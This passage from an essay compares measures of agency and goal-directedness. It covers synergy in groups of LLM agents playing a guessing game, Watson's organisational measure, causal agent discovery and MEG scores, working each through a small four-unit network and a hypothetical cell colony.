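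Taken at face value, both tests can indicate synergy between parts that don't affect each other. Suppose someone tosses two coins and leaves them on a table. Their present state gives 2 bits of information about their state a minute later, and each coin alone gives 1 bit. The common rule for redundancy counts 1 of these bits as shared, so the first test gives 1 bit of synergy. For the second test, let V be the number of heads. V gives 1.5 bits about its later value, and each coin alone gives 0.5, so Ψ is also positive, at 0.5 bits.

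Riedl therefore compares the scores with those of scrambled data. Shifting each agent's record in time, for example, preserves the agent's own habits but destroys its coordination with the others. The two coins would score the same before and after such a shift, so a group that scores higher than its shifted data has done something the coins haven't. Riedl also repeats the analysis with the common rule for redundancy, which he considers cautious because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But by the equation for synergy given earlier, a higher estimate of redundancy makes the synergy larger, so this rule makes the analysis less cautious.

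Riedl found synergy on both tests under all three prompts when pooling the groups, but the evidence from individual groups is much weaker. On the second test, about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The pooled result must therefore come from many groups with slightly low p-values or a few with extremely low ones, so it doesn't show that a typical group was synergistic. The statistical evidence on this test was also strongest for the plain prompt and weakest for the prompt about other agents, the reverse of what one would expect if the test measured teamwork.

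Other measures did differ between the prompts in the expected direction. Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, and those also told to think about others differed most consistently. The guesses of three agents together gave clear information about the group's next error only under that third prompt. Riedl concludes that the prompt turned a collection of individuals into a collective with a shared aim.

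Still, the share of groups that found the number did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need members who pursue the same goal in complementary ways. An analysis of whether the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy was inconclusive (p = 0.053). He accepts that the link is hard to establish, because synergy and success develop together during a game.

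Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 agents succeeded about as often as the GPT-4.1 groups and showed similar signs of synergy, but groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning about what the others might be thinking.

### Is the group better than its best member?

A group can have synergy and still be a poor way to do the job. Riedl says he is not trying to show that a team beats a lone agent at this game, and it would be surprising if one did. A single player who controlled the total could find any number from 1 to 100 in at most seven rounds by halving the remaining range with each guess. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of fifteen are 63% lower than for a group of three.

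Whether a group outperforms its members depends on what it is compared with. Suppose three models each answer a question correctly 60% of the time and make independent errors. A majority vote among them is right 65% of the time, so the group beats each member. But if one model's errors were equally independent across attempts, a majority vote among three of its answers would do just as well with the same amount of computation, because the gain comes from repetition and not from how the group is organised.

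The best member is also a harder standard to beat than the average one. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the average is 70% and a majority vote reaches 79%, but anyone who knew which model was best would do better to use that model alone. A fair test would therefore compare the group with its best member, given the same number of model calls or the same budget as the whole group.

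Research on people working with AI offers better evidence of a real gain. Riedl and Rosas reinterpret a study in which Riedl and Weidmann had people answer questions alone and with an AI's help. People replaced a wrong answer with a right one on 17–19% of the easiest questions and 31–38% of the hardest. Part of that difference is expected, since people make more mistakes on hard questions and have more to correct. But they also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

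Riedl and Rosas conclude that the improvement must be synergy, because an AI that fails on a question has almost no information to contribute by itself. But a failing AI can still be informative. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is always wrong carries a full bit of information about the right answer. An AI may also produce useful intermediate steps before getting the final answer wrong. The study is good evidence that the partnership can help, but weaker evidence about which kind of information caused the improvement. To measure how much the AI adds beyond extra time and a second attempt, one would also need to know how much people improve when they get both without the AI.

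### Synergy without a goal

Even perfect synergy doesn't show that a system has a goal. One way to encrypt a message is to write it in binary and combine each digit with a random key digit by exclusive-or. Neither the encrypted digit nor the key digit alone reveals anything about the message digit, but together they determine it. Each message digit therefore has a full bit of synergy, but the cipher has no goal. The four-state system similarly shows causal emergence but has no preference among its states.

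Both measures describe how states depend on one another but don't rank those states, so they can't show whether the whole ends up in a better state, for itself or for its parts. Riedl warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition, and notes that it also arises in very simple systems.

An information measure could still help by ruling some systems out. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes. A Class I system responds directly to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has internal states, so past inputs also matter, but its processing rule is fixed. A Class III system's own activity changes its processing rule. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but stress that being in Class III is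 not enough to make a system an agent.

This condition excludes the cipher, which always combines its digits in the same way. It would also exclude thermostats, although Kagan and colleagues classify them inconsistently. They list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, but these are two names for the same kind of device.

The line between a system's state and its rules depends on how the system is described. The self-optimisation model seems to belong to Class III, because learning changes the weights that govern its units. But one could also count the weights as part of its internal state, with Hebb's rule as the fixed rule that updates everything, which would put the model in Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system.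 But their own classes also need a frame of reference, at least to decide what counts as a rule.

They are right that the condition is not sufficient. A river's past flow deepens its bed, and the deeper bed changes how the river responds to the next heavy rain, yet the river has no goal it could fail to reach.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper by researchers at IBM, defines agency in a way that excludes the river. Besides the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues test for, it requires a system to generate actions towards an objective and to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. The paper argues that developers who study models one at a time underestimate both the abilities and the risks of AI systems. It classifies a language model alone as having only correlations between prompts and responses. A group of models that can use tools, observe the results and consult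 people might learn what its actions cause, so the group could have more agency than any model in it. The paper supports this with proposed mechanisms and findings from other fields, but does not measure the agency of such a group.

Its definition suggests an experiment that measures of synergy cannot replace. The experimenter could secretly swap the messages "too high" and "too low" partway through Riedl's guessing game. A group that only had synergistic habits would move further from the target, while one that was pursuing the target should notice that its corrections were making things worse and reverse them. The experimenter could then repeat the swap with half the agents replaced by recordings of their earlier guesses. If the remaining agents recovered just as well, the adaptation would depend on them as individuals, whereas if they recovered only when the others could respond, it would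 depend on the group.

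## What do the accounts say about one and the same system?

The four-unit network is small enough to score by hand, so we can compare the accounts on a single system. As before, all sixteen starting states are equally likely, and the unit that moves is the one that lowers the energy most. In the trained network (L = 4), learning has added 4 to each strong link and 3 to each of the other four links. These amounts follow from the resting states of the untrained network.

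| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average objective score (lower is better) | −4.75 | −5 |
| Starts that end in a best state | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average optimisation power | 2.875 bits | 3 bits |
| Number of resting states | 4 | 2 |
| Path from ++−− | stays there | climbs by 3, then ends 2 lower than it began |

The network improves on every row. Watson's measure, A, is 0.25, and optimisation power rises by an eighth of a bit. If Flint's target set includes every resting state, it shrinks from four states to two, and all sixteen starting states still lead into it.

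The accounts differ on how much the improvement matters. Optimisation power depends only on how the states are ranked, while A depends on how far apart their scores are. If the trap at ++−− had scored −4.9 instead of −3, learning would still have added an eighth of a bit of optimisation power, but A would have fallen to 0.0125.

The right-hand column would be the same for the links that an engineer added earlier, because it doesn't record where the links came from. Their origin matters only under the stricter version of Watson's definition, which Watson offers because a notion of agency that depends on a designer "is of little use to biology".

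### Which decisions, and whose utility?

The predictive measures can't be applied without more information. To compute the score that MacDermott and colleagues call MEG, the observer has to name the variables that count as decisions and supply either a utility function or a set of variables that the utility could depend on, because the network doesn't come with any of these specified. The observer must also be able to run other policies in the same surroundings, not just watch the system.

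Suppose the whole network makes one decision, its final arrangement, and its utility is the negative of the objective score. There are sixteen options, so the measure can be at most 4 bits. It is 2.43 bits for the untrained network and 3 bits for the trained one. The trained network cannot reach 4 bits because two arrangements are equally good, and the utility function doesn't predict which one it will choose.

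Suppose instead that unit 1 makes the decision. It sees the other three units and chooses +1 or −1, and its utility comes from its original constraints. Before learning, it always makes the better choice, so it scores 1 bit, the maximum for two options. After learning, it chooses the option with lower utility whenever units 3 and 4 have the same value and unit 2 has the opposite one. If all combinations of the other units' values are equally common, its score drops to 0.29 bits.

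So the same training makes the network look more goal-directed and the unit less so, although the unit ends up better off on average. The unit's figure is also fragile. It returns to 1 bit if we calculate the unit's utility from the learned links, or if we observe the unit only after the network has settled, because all four units then agree and unit 1 never faces the situation in which it would go against its utility. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead into different situations.

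An observer who doesn't know the utility function can search for the one that fits best, and this can change the score a great deal. In the grid with a cliff, an agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 against the real reward but 26.1 against a utility function found with a neural network. The search needs limits, because if the utility of a final arrangement may depend on the starting state, every network that always responds to a given start in the same way scores the full 4 bits, including the one with badly chosen links.

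MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem that bears on whether a whole has goals of its own. Suppose a decision D affects some variables T only through others, S. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

where each score allows any utility function over the variables in its subscript. A system that pursues something next week, for instance, must look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's conditions, if its actions can affect next week only through tomorrow.

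The same is true of the network's final arrangement and the frustration of its units. The dynamics can relieve the units only by producing an arrangement, so the network must look at least as goal-directed towards certain arrangements as towards relieving its units. Similarly, if a body's behaviour affects its cells only through the body's condition, the behaviour is at least as goal-directed towards that condition as towards the good of the cells. Prediction alone therefore can't establish that a system's real goal is to serve its parts. Watson doesn't need prediction to establish this, because he uses the parts' interests as a standard for judging the whole, not as a hypothesis about the whole's goal.

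### Reversing the weak constraints

In the original problem, the learned habit is also good behaviour. To separate the two, suppose we reverse the two weak constraints, changing w13 and w24 from 0.5 to −0.5, and leave the learned additions unchanged. The best states are now ++−− and −−++, which score −5, while the two states in which all units agree have a worse score of −3.

| After the change | Untrained network | Trained network |
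|---|---|---|
| Average objective score | −4.75 | −3.25 |
| Starts that end in a best state | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Average optimisation power | 2.875 bits | 2.125 bits |

The untrained network does as well on the new problem as on the old one, because the two problems are mirror images. The trained network now does worse than the untrained one by 1.5, so the same links have an A of 0.25 in the old environment and −1.5 in the new one.

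As with the engineer's links, the drop suggests that the learned links store something about the old constraints. To see more specifically what they store, we can compare two goals that an observer might ascribe to the network. The first is to satisfy whatever constraints hold at the time, and the second is to make all four units agree. The table gives the whole network's goal-directedness towards each goal, in bits.

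| Network and environment | Satisfying the constraints | Making all units agree |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, original | 2.43 | 2.11 |
| Trained, original | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Untrained, changed | 2.43 | 0 |
| Trained, changed | 0.96 | 2.11 |

In the original environment, the two goals predict the trained network's behaviour equally well, and observing it there for longer would not tell them apart. After the change, the goal of agreement predicts its behaviour much better. Training has moved the network from following its constraints towards producing one arrangement that used to satisfy them. MacDermott and colleagues call a goal spurious if it only happens to fit behaviour under the usual conditions. By that standard, the trained network's apparent goal of serving its parts was largely spurious.

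This is awkward for Watson but doesn't refute his measure, which requires only that the parts do better because of how the network is organised, not that the network aims at their welfare. But a positive A can't be used to predict what will happen to the parts when conditions change, and for many purposes that is what one wants to know about an agent.

### Would the network learn the new constraints?

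Kenton and colleagues would ask whether the system changes its policy when its actions have different consequences. Reversing the weak constraints changes those consequences. If the trained network's links are frozen, it barely responds. Only two of the sixteen starting states, ++−− and its mirror image, lead to a different result, because the network now stays in those states.

The untrained network responds much more. Twelve of its sixteen starts now lead somewhere new. The test therefore seems to favour the network that Watson uses as his baseline. But a ball would pass too, since it rolls left instead of right if someone tilts its track. To exclude the ball, we have to treat the slope as an input to a fixed rule, "roll downhill", and not as a consequence to which the rule adapts. The untrained network then also fails, because its units always follow the stronger pull. Abel and colleagues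 quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to.

The network adapts in the stronger sense only if it keeps learning and can also lose what it learned before. If Hebbian learning simply resumes after the change, the network gets worse. It still comes to rest with all units agreeing from fourteen of the sixteen starting states, so learning strengthens that arrangement further. After just over 100 more rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, the network is no longer held in its new best states, and the average score settles at −3.

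Letting the old learned additions fade might help, but most starts lead to the new best states only once the additions between the two pairs have dropped from 3 to below 0.25, and each visit to the old state builds them up again. If someone wipes the learned additions, the network takes just over 300 rounds to learn to reach a best state from every start.

The result of the test therefore depends on when the experimenter changes the constraints. If the experimenter reverses the weak constraints before the first round, the network learns a different arrangement in each world and passes. If the experimenter reverses them after training, it fails. As with the thermostat and its designers, the answer depends on whether we include the process that created the system, but here that process is the network's own learning.

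A reader commenting on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper objected that most people think of an agent as a physical system and would find it strange to include the process that created it. The reader also saw no clear boundary between what happens in a trial and the rules behind it, since a reflective agent can change its whole policy in response to one event. In the four-unit network, every resting state changes the links a little, so whether we count the links as fixed rules or as part of what happens depends only on how fast they change compared with how long we watch.

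### A list of moves and a hungry colony

The accounts can disagree about more than the size of a score. The cliff experiment used a grid of 40 squares. At each step the agent gained 10 points on the goal, lost 10 on the cliff and lost 1 anywhere else. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 on MEG. Suppose an engineer stores this policy as a list, with one move for each square.

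The list is an excellent controller, but its entries have no conflicts to resolve, because each gives its move when the agent is on its square and none prevents another from doing so. On Watson's measure, A, the list therefore has zero agency relative to its entries. If the engineer shuffles the moves, the agent will probably walk off the cliff, but A is still zero because every entry gives its move as reliably as before. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, the list is not an agent because it cannot adapt if the goal moves, although the list and the engineer together may be one.

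The opposite case is a system that relieves conflicts among its parts without seeming to pursue anything. A hypothetical example is a colony of ten cells with sugar to its left and nitrogen to its right. Every morning seven cells need one food and three need the other, and the food the majority needs varies at random. The colony moves only if at least nine cells pull the same way. When each cell pulls towards the food it needs, the colony doesn't move and no cell eats.

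If links then form that make the minority pull with the majority, seven cells eat each day and the other three wait until they are in the majority. The colony also escapes traps like ++−−, where the first cell to change sides pulls away from its own food and achieves nothing until a second cell joins it. Watson's measure gives the colony a clearly positive score.

An observer who records only where the colony goes sees it move left on half the days and right on the other half, with no pattern. No utility function over the colony's position predicts this better than tossing a coin, so the colony's goal-directedness is 0 bits. If the observer also records what each cell needs, and uses the number of cells fed as the utility, the score rises to the maximum of 1 bit a day.

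So a utility function does predict the colony, but only for someone who already knows which parts to look at and what they need. The score of 0 bits is misleadingly low, as MacDermott and colleagues warn can happen. With ten cells and two foods, the missing utility function is short. In a colony of thousands of cells, each with its own mixture of needs, it might be as long as a list of the cells. An observer who penalised complicated goals, as Orseau and colleagues propose, could then reasonably prefer a mechanical description, even though the colony met its cells' needs just as well.

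### Where the accounts really differ

These cases point to four differences.

| | Watson | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the standard? | What the parts tend to do | Whatever outcomes the system adapts its policy to | A utility function that the observer assigns or finds by search |
| Does past learning matter? | Only in the stricter version, which requires the parts to be able to organise themselves | Yes, if the system needs it in order to adapt | No |
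| What must one separate first? | The whole into parts, with the constraints between them | Events from the rules behind them | Decisions from everything else |
| What is the result relative to? | The scale of the parts, and the environment | The choice of variables | The variables, the utility function and the situations observed |

The first difference is the hardest to remove. The network's scores of 2.43 and 3 bits come from giving the whole a utility equal to the total satisfaction of its parts. Even with this utility, which is meant to bring the accounts together, MEG measures how well the utility predicts the network's behaviour, not how much the parts gain. A network that always ended in the worst states would also score 3 bits, because avoiding a goal is as predictable as reaching it, but its A would be strongly negative.

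Watson's stricter version and *Discovering Agents* differ less over learning than they seem to. Both consider the process that produced a system's present behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. Watson requires that process to take place among the system's parts, while *Discovering Agents* extends the system to include the process wherever it takes place, even if that means including a designer. A network designed by an engineer therefore fails Watson's test, but it passes the test in *Discovering Agents* if the engineer counts as part of the system.

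Watson also doesn't need a boundary between an agent and its environment, since he compares the same parts under two organisations. The causal approach doesn't need one in advance either, because its procedure identifies which of a given set of variables are an agent's decisions. But its result depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning program in which a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* chooses the action with the highest prediction. Their procedure finds two agents. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's is the value the critic assigns to the chosen action. Neither has the reward itself as its utility. If the observer leaves the critic's variables out of the model, the procedure finds a single agent whose utility is the reward.

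Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate, though the second is less detailed. The program as a whole therefore has a goal that neither of its parts has, which Watson's approach is not meant to explain. He would ask whether working together leaves the actor and the critic less frustrated. An accurate critic has no errors left to correct, but the actor would score even higher with a critic that overrated everything, so the best outcome for the actor is not the one that earns the most reward.

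The procedure can also merge agents that most people would consider separate. When a human and a robot share one utility function, it assigns all their decisions to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error and hope to correct it. The error is still interesting for questions about parts and wholes, because under this procedure a shared goal is enough to make several decision-makers one agent.

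The same rule can count the four-unit network as four agents or as one, depending on which scores the observer records, even though the units behave identically in both cases. Suppose each unit can learn which value serves it best. If the observer records one score for each unit, the procedure finds four agents, each adapting to its own score. If the observer instead records one score for each constraint, units 1 and 2 both adapt to the score for the link between them, units 1 and 3 to the score for theirs, and so on around the network. These shared scores connect all four units, so the procedure finds one agent.
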